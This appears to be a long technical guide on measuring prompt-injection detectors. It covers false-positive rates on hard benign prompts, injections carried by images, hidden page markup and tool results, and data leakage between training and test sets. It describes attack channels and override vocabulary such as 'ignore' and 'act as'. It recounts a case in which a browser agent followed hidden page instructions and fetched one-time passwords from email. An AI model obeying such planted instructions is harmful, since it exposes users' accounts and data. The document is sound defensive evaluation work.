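A hypothetical word that ranks 2,000th in the ordinary requests and 50th in the attacks has a difference of 1,950. Words with large differences became candidate trigger words. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed candidates with no real connection to attacks, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts: 113 with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu had the model check the texts for possible injections and reviewed them by hand.

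NotInject is good at exposing *shortcut learning*, in which a detector relies on a surface feature that happens to predict the label in its training data. If "ignore" appears in thousands of attacks and hardly any benign examples, a detector can do very well in training by flagging the word, and it will also do well on test data from the same sources. NotInject includes the word in benign prompts. In one of Li and Liu's examples, a user asks whether to ignore a warning in some code. Protect AI's detector put most of its attention on "ignore" and flagged the question.

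Li and Liu tested detectors on NotInject, on benign prompts from PINT and WildGuard, and on attacks from PINT and BIPIA. The FPRs below are 100% minus their accuracy figures.

| Detector | FPR on NotInject | FPR on PINT and WildGuard | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Protect AI | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
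| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

The first Prompt Guard flagged 336 of the 339 texts in NotInject, all of which are benign, perhaps partly because of the model's confusing labels. Its 97.1% recall is therefore almost worthless. Li and Liu describe an accuracy of around 60% on NotInject as close to random guessing, but the set is easier to pass than that comparison suggests, because a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 comes close to that score because it flags very little, even when the text is an attack.

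### The PIGuard remedy

Li and Liu designed InjecGuard (now PIGuard) to avoid the shortcut. They first trained a DeBERTa model on 20 public datasets plus 435 generated attacks in formats such as email and JSON. Next, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token the detector flagged showed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 benign texts around random combinations of the flagged tokens, added these texts to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch.

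| Training | FPR on NotInject | FPR on PINT and WildGuard | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With the 435 generated attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With the 1,000 benign texts as well | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The extra attacks in the second row made up less than 1% of the training data, but they improved recall and made over-defense considerably worse. Adding the benign texts lowered over-defense to below its original level without reducing recall. A standard method for suppressing shortcuts lowered the NotInject FPR almost as far, to 13.3%, but recall dropped to 65.5%. Retraining from scratch also mattered, since continuing to train the existing detector on the new texts left the FPR at 31.9%.

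In *PIGuard*, the published version of this work, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim a 30.4% improvement over the best existing model, down from 30.8% in the first version. The earlier figure is a relative gain over Protect AI's detector in the average of the three accuracies, from 63.8% to 83.5%, or about 20 percentage points. With an FPR of 14.3%, the new model still wrongly flags about one in seven benign inputs. The developer of *PIGuard onnx*, a converted copy on Hugging Face, recommends a threshold of 0.9 because the default of 0.5 blocks too much benign text, but one developer's recommendation is weak evidence.

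### Whether NotInject is still hard

Li and Liu caution that NotInject may not capture the variety of real benign inputs and may therefore understate over-defense, particularly in fields such as healthcare and finance. Some evidence supports their concern about variety. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) ran three small language models as injection judges on NotInject and on the benign half of Qualifire's benchmark, which was not built around trigger words.

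| Judge | FPR on NotInject | FPR on Qualifire's benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.5% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.9% | 5.4% |

All three raised more false alarms on Qualifire's prompts. Wu and Maslowski had adjusted their instructions to the judges using nine NotInject prompts, which they then left out of the test, so the instructions were slightly better suited to NotInject. That seems unlikely to account for Gemma's 17-point gap.

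Newer safety classifiers do fairly well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false positives for two of them, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma. Granite did worst, with an FPR of 1.8% on texts with one trigger word and 10.6% on texts with three. These are general classifiers for unsafe content, so a low FPR may only mean that they don't react to injection vocabulary, and it doesn't measure how many injections they catch. The set is also too small to confirm a very low FPR. By the usual 95% confidence bound, a detector that flags none of the 339 texts could still have a true FPR of nearly 0.9% on texts of this kind.

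The choice of benign examples may change which detector scores best. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on the same data and tested them on three combinations of attacks and benign examples: HarmBench attacks with Alpaca, attacks from another public list with NotInject, and Qualifire's own mixture. Fine-tuned text classifiers led on the Alpaca test, but a simple model that weights words and word pairs was unexpectedly competitive on the NotInject test. The attacks changed along with the benign examples, so it isn't clear which altered the ranking. Keeping the attacks fixed and swapping only the benign set would isolate the effect of the benign examples.

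### Real questions about security

A language model wrote NotInject's texts around chosen words. Shire and Kim wanted to test detectors on prompts that people had written about subjects close to prompt injection. The ordinary benign prompts in PIDS-Bench don't test this because they are mostly paraphrases of Alpaca and similar instruction sets, so Shire and Kim assembled a separate set of 1,472 hard benign prompts from two kinds of source.

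They took 872 prompts from public corpora: 664 from the LMSYS chat logs, 140 from OpenAssistant and 68 from Dolly. They selected these with a filter for topics such as security, system prompts and instructions. They did not use detector flags to select prompts, which would have guaranteed a high FPR. They wrote the other 600 prompts to concentrate the features that confuse detectors. Those 600 are divided equally among eight families, including security education, red-team framing, guardrail design and harmless role-play.

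A high FPR on such a set would mean little if some of the prompts were attacks. Shire reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 197 clearly benign. A second annotator, who saw neither those labels nor any detector's output, agreed on 199 of the 200. The two agreed much less (75.5%) on which prompts were security-related, but that label doesn't affect the FPR. Shire and Kim put the labeling error rate at 0.5%, counting only the one disagreement. Counting the three doubtful prompts gives 1.5%, still far too low to explain the results. Both annotators belonged to the project, so an outside check would be useful.

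Shire and Kim trained three detectors on PIDS-Bench and measured them at a threshold of 0.5. The figures for DistilBERT and DeBERTa are averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

| Detector | FPR, ordinary test prompts | FPR, 872 external prompts | FPR, 600 authored prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
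| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa has an F1 of 0.988 on the main test, but it blocks nearly a third of real prompts on security-related topics.

Vocabulary explains part of this. The words that push the word-frequency model hardest toward "injection" include "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". Terms for overriding instructions appear in 22.7% of the external prompts. A benign request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking scored 0.850. A crude list of keywords and patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test but flagged 22.9% of the hard benign set.

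False positives also depend on a prompt's form. Shire and Kim tagged external prompts that contain explicit constructions such as "act as a..." or "run the following script". DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the tagged prompts and 24.7% of the rest. Its FPR also varied by corpus, at 37.0% on LMSYS, 18.3% on OpenAssistant and 4.7% on Dolly. The 31.4% average therefore mainly reflects LMSYS, and weighting the corpora equally would lower it to 20.0%. Dolly's prompts were fairly easy for DeBERTa even though a filter had selected the most suspicious-looking ones.

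Shire and Kim suspect that training specifically on injections causes the over-defense, because Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, which have broader aims, raised fewer false alarms than their own detectors. Protect AI's injection detector doesn't fit this account very well, since it flagged 8.3% of the external prompts while catching 85.8% of the attacks in the main test. DeBERTa-PI, another outside injection detector, flagged 82.5% of the same prompts. The benign training examples for the three detectors in the table came mostly from rewritten instruction sets, which could contribute just as much to the over-defense.

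### Raising the threshold

An operator who sees too many false alarms will usually try a higher threshold first. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.002, for all three detectors and all five training runs. No detector had a threshold that gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test and an FPR of at most 10% on the external prompts.

| Detector | Lowest FPR on external prompts with F1 of at least 0.95 |
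|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 22.6% |
| Word-frequency model | 24.1% |
| DistilBERT | 27.7% |

These are averages. The best single run, of DistilBERT, reached 12.3%. An FPR of 10% would be far too high for most applications.

Changing the threshold helps little because the detector scores most hard benign prompts near 0 or 1. In one DeBERTa run, 62.8% of them scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, so the detector was confidently wrong about nearly a third. A threshold high enough to let those prompts through would also let through too many attacks. The usual recalibration methods don't solve this either, because they rescale the scores without changing their order.

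### Adding hard benign examples to the training data

Shire and Kim then added 419 authored hard benign prompts, none of them from the test, to the training data and retrained both neural detectors.

| Test prompts | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 authored | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| 872 external | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
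| All 1,472 | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |

Testing only on authored prompts would have made over-defense look solved. On the external prompts, DeBERTa didn't improve at all, and DistilBERT's improvement varied so much between runs that it could be chance. The combined row is also misleading, because it makes over-defense appear to have fallen by half everywhere. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference on the external set.

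Shire and Kim call this pattern *provenance-sensitive over-defense*, where provenance means where an example came from and how it was made. Their result shows that a detector can learn the style of a particular set of authored examples without learning not to flag other harmless prompts. It doesn't show that hard benign examples are useless in training, because Shire and Kim did not try training on real prompts like the external ones.

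PIGuard's success on NotInject may have the same weakness. Li and Liu used GPT-4o-mini to write both NotInject and the 1,000 extra training texts, basing each text on one, two or three chosen words. The extra texts cut the FPR from 35.7% to 12.7% on NotInject, but only from 18.6% to 14.3% on the PINT and WildGuard prompts. Some of the benefit carried over, unlike with DeBERTa in Shire and Kim's experiment, but the NotInject figure exaggerates the improvement.

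### Specialized subjects

Benign text on subjects other than security can be hard to classify. Shire and Kim also tested 250 benign texts from each of four professional fields. The legal texts come from European Court of Human Rights cases.

| Field | FPR of DistilBERT (± standard deviation over five runs) | FPR of word-frequency model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% ± 0.2 | 0.0% |
| Finance | 1.0% ± 0.9 | 1.2% |
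| Code | 2.9% ± 2.2 | 0.4% |
| Law | 25.4% ± 19.8 | 25.2% |

The legal figure for DistilBERT is nearly useless as an estimate because its standard deviation is almost as large as the average. The five runs differed only in their random seed, so two operators following identical instructions could get very different detectors for legal text. The word-frequency model gives the same result every time, and its 25.2% makes it more believable that legal text is a real problem.

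Medicine and finance, the fields that Li and Liu singled out, produced almost no false positives here. This is only mild evidence against their guess, since one source per field can't represent everything a hospital or bank would send through a detector, but it is a good reason to measure a field before assuming it is hard. Pooling the four sources would give DistilBERT an FPR of about 7%, which doesn't describe its performance on any of them.

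### Weighting the rates by traffic

Shire and Kim state that their FPRs are stress rates, not forecasts for a deployed detector. A forecast would require knowing, among other things, how often security-related requests occur in the application. The 1.2% rate on ordinary test prompts is not a forecast either, because hardly any application receives only paraphrased Alpaca prompts.

The arithmetic for combining rates is simple. If a share *h* of an application's benign traffic is hard, then:

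overall FPR = (1 − *h*) × ordinary FPR + *h* × hard FPR

Take two invented detectors. Detector A flags 1% of ordinary benign inputs and 30% of hard ones. Detector B flags 5% and 8%.

| Application | Hard share of benign traffic | Overall FPR of A | Overall FPR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe assistant | 1% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Software help desk | 10% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Security training chatbot | 50% | 15.5% | 6.5% |

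A is the better choice on false alarms for the recipe assistant and B for the training chatbot. They break even when about 15% of the benign traffic is hard. A test with no hard benign examples would favor A everywhere, and a test with nothing else would favor B everywhere. (Recall matters too, of course, and this comparison leaves it out.)

A small share of hard inputs can also cause most of the false alarms. At the help desk, hard inputs are a tenth of the benign requests but contribute 3.0 percentage points of A's 3.9% false-alarm rate, or about three-quarters of its false alarms. The people most affected by A are therefore a small group who are blocked repeatedly.

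The formula works for any number of categories, and two are usually too few. An assistant that reads email and legal documents, for example, needs a separate rate for each. The formula also assumes that the hard examples in the test resemble the hard inputs in the traffic. Using DeBERTa's 48.1% for authored prompts would give a precise-looking result with very little evidence to support it.

### A procedure for picking sources

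The following order of work suits a builder who has a particular application in mind.

1. List every kind of text that will pass through the detector, including emails, documents and tool output as well as users' own prompts. Estimate the share of each, preferably from a sample of the application's logs.

2. Find a benign source for each kind of text. The suggestions below are starting points, and real traffic is better than any of them.

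| Application | Ordinary benign text | Hard benign text to look for |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | LMSYS, OpenAssistant | Role-play, "act as" requests, questions about prompts |
| Email assistant | Enron emails | Orders meant for the human reader, corrections that say to disregard an earlier message |
| Coding assistant | CodeSearchNet | Installation commands, questions about ignoring warnings or overriding settings |
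| Legal assistant | Court judgments | Clauses that cancel or replace earlier terms |
| Security help desk | Past support questions | Incident reports, explanations that quote an attack |

3. Select the hard examples by topic or form, not by whether some detector flags them. Have two people label a sample independently, without seeing any detector's scores. Real chat logs contain some actual attacks, and every attack with a benign label can turn a correct detection into a false positive.

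4. Fill gaps with written or generated examples only where real ones are missing, and keep them in a separate group. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, offer a way to generate attacks and benign prompts for a specific context from a few examples. This should suit an application better than a general list does, but Shire and Kim point out that a model writes the benign prompts around trigger words, as it did for NotInject.

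5. If hard benign examples go into the training data, take those in the test from a different source. Otherwise the test will mostly measure whether the detector has learned one writer's style.

6. Keep an easy set such as Dolly, mainly to catch a detector that is broken outright. A detector that flags many Dolly prompts is probably unusable, whereas one that flags none of them has passed a very low bar.

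7. Report the FPR and the number of examples for each source separately, then the weighted figure with the shares behind it. An operator with different traffic can then replace the shares and recalculate.

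## Covering images, audio, tool outputs and other formats

Most of the examples described so far are plain text. If an application also reads screenshots or web pages, recall on text overstates how well the detector protects it. Suppose a detector catches 95% of text attacks, but 30% of all attacks arrive in images that it never reads. Its overall recall is then:

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 0% = 66.5%

A text-only benchmark doesn't reveal this gap, and neither does the FPR, because a detector raises no false alarms on a channel it never reads. The 30% can also rise, since attackers who learn that a detector skips images have a good reason to use them. If images carried 60% of attacks, overall recall would be 38%.

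### How injections arrive outside plain text

| Channel | What carries the injection | What a text detector receives |
|---|---|---|
| Image or screenshot | Visible writing, such as a post or pop-up | Nothing, unless another program extracts the words |
| Altered pixels | Changes too slight for a person to notice | Nothing, or a caption that another model wrote |
| Speech | Words in a recording or call | A transcript, if the system makes one |
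| Hidden page markup | Text or code that the browser doesn't show the user | Whatever the page converter keeps |
| Document metadata | Fields such as a title or an image description | The fields, if the application passes them on |
| Tool results | Text from a search, database or other software tool | The text, often inside a data format such as JSON |

Prompt injection through hidden markup has already worked against a commercial product. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), the security team at the browser company Brave hid instructions in page elements that users couldn't see. When a user asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to summarize the page, it carried out the instructions, which included fetching one-time passwords from email.

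### How researchers build multimodal test sets

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on six published attacks on web agents, which are AI systems that operate websites for a user. It contains the text that each attack plants in a page, such as a comment or an email, along with altered product images and screenshots of attacked pages. Two annotators read the 991 malicious texts and agreed that 601 contain an explicit instruction. The rest are meant to mislead the agent without one.

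Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built *VPI-Bench*, a set of 306 attacked pages for testing agents. They made working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email client and Messenger, partly from real screenshots, and put visible malicious instructions in pop-ups, emails and chat messages. Three language models vote on whether an agent attempted the attacker's task and whether it finished. Every case contains an attack, so the set can't be used to measure a detector's FPR. Liu and colleagues used the VPI-Bench attack for 145 of their malicious screenshots and found benign pages to go with them.

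*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took most of its attacks from real websites. A classifier and 25 text patterns picked out about 1.15 million candidates from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three language models each voted twice on every distinct page, and Chen and colleagues kept those with at least four of the six votes. After further checks, 32,187 attacks from real sites remained. Another 6,488 came from the earlier BrowseSafe benchmark, which has 14,719 pages but no screenshots.

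Every attacked page in BrowseSafe++ has a clean copy, and both come in four views: HTML source code, Markdown (a simplified text version), the accessibility tree (a structured description made for screen readers), and a screenshot.

| Test set | Attacks | Benign examples | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAInjectBench, text | 991 | 2,707 | 27% |
| WAInjectBench, images | 2,022 | 948 | 68% |
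| VPI-Bench | 306 | 0 | 100% |
| BrowseSafe++ | 38,675 | 38,675 | 50% |

BrowseSafe++, like any collection of captured attacks, contains only attacks that somebody's tools recognized, so recall measured on it is probably too high. GPT-5.5, one of the voting models, is also one of the detectors Chen and colleagues tested.

Image counts can exaggerate variety, just as text counts can. In WAInjectBench, 496 screenshots come from 62 malicious page elements, each placed at eight locations.

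### Whether the type of image gives away the label

If every attack in a dataset is a screenshot and every benign example is a photograph, a detector can get a perfect score by telling screenshots from photographs. Liu and colleagues trained one image detector on 1,000 benign photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 1,000 malicious images from another project. The detector wrongly flagged 1 of 226 benign images taken from web pages but 87 of 722 benign screenshots (12%), probably because its benign training images included nothing that looked like a screenshot.

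For text, Liu and colleagues matched the two classes well, collecting benign comments, emails, captions and interface text to correspond to the malicious ones. Different models had written the benign and malicious captions, so the team had the model that wrote the malicious captions rewrite the benign ones. None of the text detectors flagged any of the rewritten captions, so the model's writing style was not triggering them. Any builder who uses generated captions can run this check with little effort.

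The images match less well. Some agents use screenshots with numbered boxes drawn around the buttons and links. Half the benign screenshots and most of the malicious ones have these boxes, but the 500 from an attack called WebInject do not. Roughly 77% of the screenshots with boxes are therefore attacks, compared with 58% of those without. This difference is too small to explain a high score.

Pop-ups are a greater concern. Some of the attacks add a pop-up to the page, but the benign screenshots have no harmless pop-ups added, so a detector could score well by flagging every pop-up. VPI-Bench attacks on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News also use pop-ups, so anyone adding benign pages to that set should include cookie notices and newsletter offers.

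Pairing the pages in BrowseSafe++ removes most differences in topic and layout, but a detector trained on the pairs could still learn either of two clues. First, a language model rewrote the page around each injection to protect privacy but left the injection unchanged, so the injection may be the only passage in its original wording. Second, the attacked copy has a passage that the clean copy lacks. Inserting harmless, unrewritten passages into some clean copies would show whether the detector had learned either one.

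### The same attack as text and as an image

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge both the text and the images, which allows a fairly direct comparison. GPT-4o's false positive rate was about 0.1% on text and 0.2% on images.

| Attack | Recall on text | Recall on images |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious posts and issue reports (WASP) | 60.7% | 92.9% |
| Pop-ups, emails and messages (VPI-Bench) | 86.9% | 93.8% |
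| Added page elements with explicit instructions (EIA) | 91.9% | 77.6% |
| Pop-ups (a separate attack) | 0.9% | 75.5% |
| Product images with altered pixels (VWA-Adv) | 12.8% | 3.0% |
| Whole pages with altered pixels (WebInject) | No text to test | 0.0% |

Detectors that used screenshots did much better than text detectors on pop-ups, where other text obscured the instruction from the text detectors. Text detectors did better on added page elements, which the attacker had designed to blend in with the page.

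None of the detectors did well at detecting altered pixels. Liu and colleagues also combined five image detectors, counting an image as malicious if any of them flagged it. The combination flagged a smaller share of WebInject attack screenshots (12.8%) than of benign screenshots (16.8%).

GPT-4o's overall recall on malicious images was 38%, largely because 1,081 of the 2,022 images had altered pixels. Its recall on the other 941 was 81%, which is the more relevant figure for a buyer mainly concerned about visible writing. A buyer also worried about pixel attacks needs the separate rows.

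Chen and colleagues tested four detectors on both HTML and screenshots. The recall figures below are inferred from the reported accuracy and FPR.

| Detector | HTML recall | HTML FPR | Screenshot recall | Screenshot FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 93% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 45.9% | 83% | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 64% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95% | 48.4% | 25% | 6.7% |

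GPT-5.4 nano's false positive rate is much lower on screenshots only because it flags so few of them. BrowseSafe-Guard is a pair of small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, that Chen and colleagues trained on other pages from the same benchmark. This training gives it an advantage over the three general models, which were given only a prompt.

Larger models also raised many false alarms. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the prompted models in all three text views, at about 0.91, but flagged 14–15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4–5% and had a lower F1, between 0.84 and 0.87. Some rankings changed with the view. GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but ranked below it on Markdown and the accessibility tree.

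### What a text detector sees after extraction

A team can use a text detector on other formats by extracting the text first. Optical character recognition (OCR) reads the words in an image, speech recognition produces a transcript, and converters turn web pages and documents into plain text. The detector receives only this extracted text, which may be missing words or have them in the wrong order.

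Hidden markup can cause both missed injections and false positives. The detector can't catch an injection in a page comment if the converter drops the comment but the agent still reads it. It may also block a harmless page if the converter keeps a comment that the agent never sees. The detector should therefore read the same version of the page as the agent, and if the agent uses both HTML and screenshots, both need screening.

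To keep extraction errors out of their comparison, Chen and colleagues checked that each injection appeared in all four views and moved it elsewhere on the page if it didn't. Differences between views should therefore reflect the detectors rather than lost text, but an operator still has to find out how much text their own converter loses. The rule also favors visible text. About 90% of the attacks are in ordinary paragraphs, posts, shared documents, messages and code pages, and only about 8% are in hidden text or markup. The rule is hard to reconcile with the 246 attacks labeled as HTML comments, which browsers don't display.

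Even when the whole injection survives, the view can affect recall. On Markdown, recall dropped by 14–16 percentage points for three kinds of attack, including those that assign the agent a new role, but by 4 points for explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text views counted as a detection. However, checking three views also gives the detector three chances to raise a false alarm.

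To separate extraction errors from detector errors, a builder can keep the exact words of each injection and run the detector twice, once on those words and once on the extracted text. Here is an invented result for 200 images that contain attacks:

| | Flagged from exact words | Missed from exact words |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged from extracted text | 148 | 2 |
| Missed from extracted text | 42 | 8 |

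The detector's recall is 95% on the exact words (190 of 200) and 75% on the text extracted by OCR (150 of 200). Better OCR could recover up to 42 of the 50 misses, but the other 8 need a better detector because it misses them even in the exact words. The detector caught 2 injections only in the extracted text, where garbling happened to make them look suspicious. Running the same test on benign images shows how many false alarms garbling causes.

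The method also works for speech, with a written script in place of the exact words. WAInjectBench, VPI-Bench and BrowseSafe++ don't include audio, so a team whose assistant takes calls may have to record its own examples. The same people should read both the attacks and the benign scripts, over the same kind of connection. Otherwise a synthetic voice or a clearer recording could reveal the label. A detector that uses transcripts can check only the words, which matters if the main model processes the audio directly.

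### Tool outputs and structured text

An injection in a tool result can look exactly like a legitimate request. Fomin gives an example from InjecAgent in which a user asks for details of a laptop, and the returned product description contains a polite request to email the user's search history to someone. The same sentence would be harmless if the user had typed it, so the detector's input must show that it came from a product page.

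Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaGuard accept only text. They have no input for a tool schema (the description of the available tools and their inputs), so Fomin could not run them on attacks that involve agent tool calls. A team can still pass them a tool's output as plain text, and Prompt Guard 2 did well in Meta's own AgentDojo test, but plain text loses much of the information about who wrote what. Comparisons between detectors shouldn't count a missing result as a failure, although an unread tool channel has a recall of zero in the coverage sum.

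Formatting alone can cause false alarms. To test structural shift, Shire and Kim changed 333 benign prompts and 333 attacks in three ways: wrapping each as a value in JSON, a common format for tool output; padding it with text to resemble a retrieved document; and adding a prefix that resembles a system prompt. DeBERTa flagged 72% of the benign prompts in JSON, 80% of the padded ones and 92% of those with the prefix, for an overall false positive rate of 81%.

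All 333 prompts came from the hard benign set, which many detectors flagged heavily before any change, so the 81% is not the rate for ordinary text in JSON. The next table gives each detector's FPR on the full hard benign set for comparison.

| Detector | FPR on hard benign prompts | FPR after the format changes |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| DistilBERT | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Word-frequency model | 40.9% | 79.2% |
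| Protect AI | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 80.4% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.0% | 22.2% |

The comparison is approximate because the 333 prompts are only part of the hard benign set, but such a large rise in most of the detectors is hard to dismiss. The word-frequency model ignores layout, so its FPR must have risen because of the added words. For the other detectors, training data may be part of the cause. Some attacks in PIDS-Bench involve tool calls or responses, while its benign prompts are mostly everyday requests, so a detector could learn to associate data formats with attacks.

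The prefix result needs the most caution because an official-looking prefix could change the meaning of a borderline prompt, and independent annotators did not check the altered prompts. Testing ordinary benign prompts wrapped in the same three ways would show how much of the problem comes from format alone. A team should also test with the formats its own tools produce, putting attacks and benign text in the same wrapper.

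### Long documents

Many detectors read only a few hundred words at a time, so an operator has to cut a long document into chunks. If one flagged chunk is enough to block the document, false positives accumulate. With *n* chunks and independent errors:

document FPR = 1 − (1 − chunk FPR)^*n*

| Chunk FPR | 5 chunks | 20 chunks | 100 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
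| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Liu and colleagues' 806 benign comments and issue reports come from 120 web pages, about 6.7 per page. A combination of five text detectors flagged 2.48% of the individual texts, which implies it would flag 15.5% of the pages.

Errors on chunks of the same document usually aren't independent. The chunks share vocabulary and style, so a detector that wrongly flags one is more likely to flag another. False positives then cluster in fewer documents, and the true document FPR is lower than the formula gives. The formula is useful as a rough warning, but testing the detector on whole documents is better.

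BrowseSafe-Guard's text detector reads a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest window score as the page's score. Chen and colleagues set the threshold on whole pages, so the detector's 1.4% false-positive rate on HTML already accounts for the number of windows. The overlap also makes a cut less likely to split an injection.

Benchmark results should include documents that a detector can't process. Jev 1.13, a commercial-style classifier, could process only 88% of the HTML pages because the rest exceeded its length limit, and Chen and colleagues left those out of its results. Its recall on the pages it processed was about 92%, but would drop to about 81% if an operator let the unprocessed pages through and they contained attacks as often as the others.

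When a language model is used as a judge, its measured false-positive rate depends on how refusals are counted. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to classify 25–30% of the pages. On HTML, its false-positive rate was 6.5% on the pages it classified and 23.6% when refusals counted as flags.

### Other languages

PIDS-Bench is entirely in English. BrowseSafe++ covers dozens of languages, but most injections are in English even when the page isn't, and its test split has few examples for many of those languages.

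| Language | Test pages | Test injections |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7,206 | 8,350 |
| Russian | 748 | 123 |
| Japanese | 199 | 17 |
| Hindi | 82 | 4 |

The test's four Hindi injections are too few to establish recall in that language. Its 17 Japanese injections are hardly better, since a detector that caught them all could still miss up to about 16% of such attacks by the usual 95% bound. A single F1 score for the whole test mostly measures performance on English injections.

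In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common. This reflects real attacks, but if Japanese pages in the training data contain English only when they contain an attack, a detector can learn to flag the English instead of the attack. Clean Japanese pages with harmless English passages, such as product descriptions, would test for this.

A builder who translates existing examples should use the same tool for the attacks and the benign texts, so that translation errors don't distinguish one class from the other. A fluent speaker should then check that each translated attack is still an attack. Recall and FPR need separate figures for each language, because a detector that flags everything in an unfamiliar language would have perfect recall there.

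### A coverage table

A team can report these results in a table with one row per channel. The channels shouldn't overlap, so a web page that the agent reads as a screenshot belongs under screenshots only. Languages and document lengths can vary within a channel, so they are better in a second table.

Each channel's share of traffic, taken from the application's logs, is its weight in the overall FPR. For overall recall, the weight is the channel's share of attacks, which is usually a guess, so trying several values is worthwhile. A detector has 0% recall on a channel it can't read. If it can read the channel but nobody has tested it there, the cell should be marked "unknown".

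The first two rows use invented numbers that match the coverage sum above.

| Channel | Share of traffic | Assumed share of attacks | Attacks / benign examples tested | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Example: all text* | *90%* | *70%* | *500 / 2,000* | *95%* | *1%* |
| *Example: images, not read* | *10%* | *30%* | *0 / 0* | *0%* | *0%* |
| User prompts | | | | | |
| Emails and documents | | | | | |
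| Document metadata | | | | | |
| Web pages as HTML or text | | | | | |
| Screenshots and other images | | | | | |
| Speech | | | | | |
| Tool results | | | | | |

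## Splitting the data so that the test is not a copy of the training set

A builder with examples for every channel must divide them into a training set and a test set, which should contain only text that is new to the detector. The usual method is to shuffle all the rows and set aside a fifth of them for testing. With prompt-injection data, this tends to inflate the score because many rows are copies or rewordings of each other, and a detector can often identify which dataset a row came from.

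### Copies on both sides of the split

Suppose a share *d* of the test attacks also appear in the training set, and the detector catches all of them. If its recall on new attacks is *r*, then:

measured recall = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *r*

If 30% of the attacks in the test set are copies of training examples, and a detector catches all of those copies but only 70% of new attacks, its measured recall is 79%. Copied benign examples make the false positive rate look too low in the same way.

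A plain text comparison finds exact copies but misses near-duplicates, which differ in a few words or characters. Paraphrases are even harder to find, and builders produce them in bulk. Suppose a builder has a language model write three paraphrases of every attack, then puts a random 80% of all rows in the training set. Each attack in the test set has three relatives, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is 0.2³, or 0.8%. More than 99% of the test attacks would therefore have a relative in the training set.

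### Test data that the detector has already seen

Even a perfectly split dataset can overrate someone else's detector if that detector was trained on the same public lists. According to *Prompt-Injection Classification* (Behring, 2026), one developer's project write-up that has not been peer-reviewed, Protect AI trained both versions of its detector on deepset's list and on a list from the Gandalf game. Testing either version on those lists would partly measure memorization. The system prompt shared by the password-game prompts in Fomin's data is one possible reason Protect AI's model flagged all of them, and this training may be another.

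A buyer can compare a test's sources with the training data listed in the detector's documentation. If the maker doesn't list any training data, examples written after the detector's release are safer to test on.

### When the source gives away the label

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 benign Enron emails and 10,000 prompts from the Mosscap password game that are labeled as attacks, each preceded by the same password instructions. A detector could classify every row correctly by treating anything with password instructions as an attack and any email as benign. It would then miss an injection in an email and flag a harmless question that came after the password instructions.

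Removing duplicates doesn't help, because the problem can occur without any copied rows. A random split doesn't reveal it either, because the test emails also come from Enron and the test attacks also come from Mosscap.

Fomin measured how easily a classifier can recognize which dataset an example came from. A simple classifier using the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, identified the correct dataset out of 18 for 89.1% of examples. Its accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time, and always naming the largest dataset about 14%. These results show that a detector could use the source as a shortcut, but not that it does.

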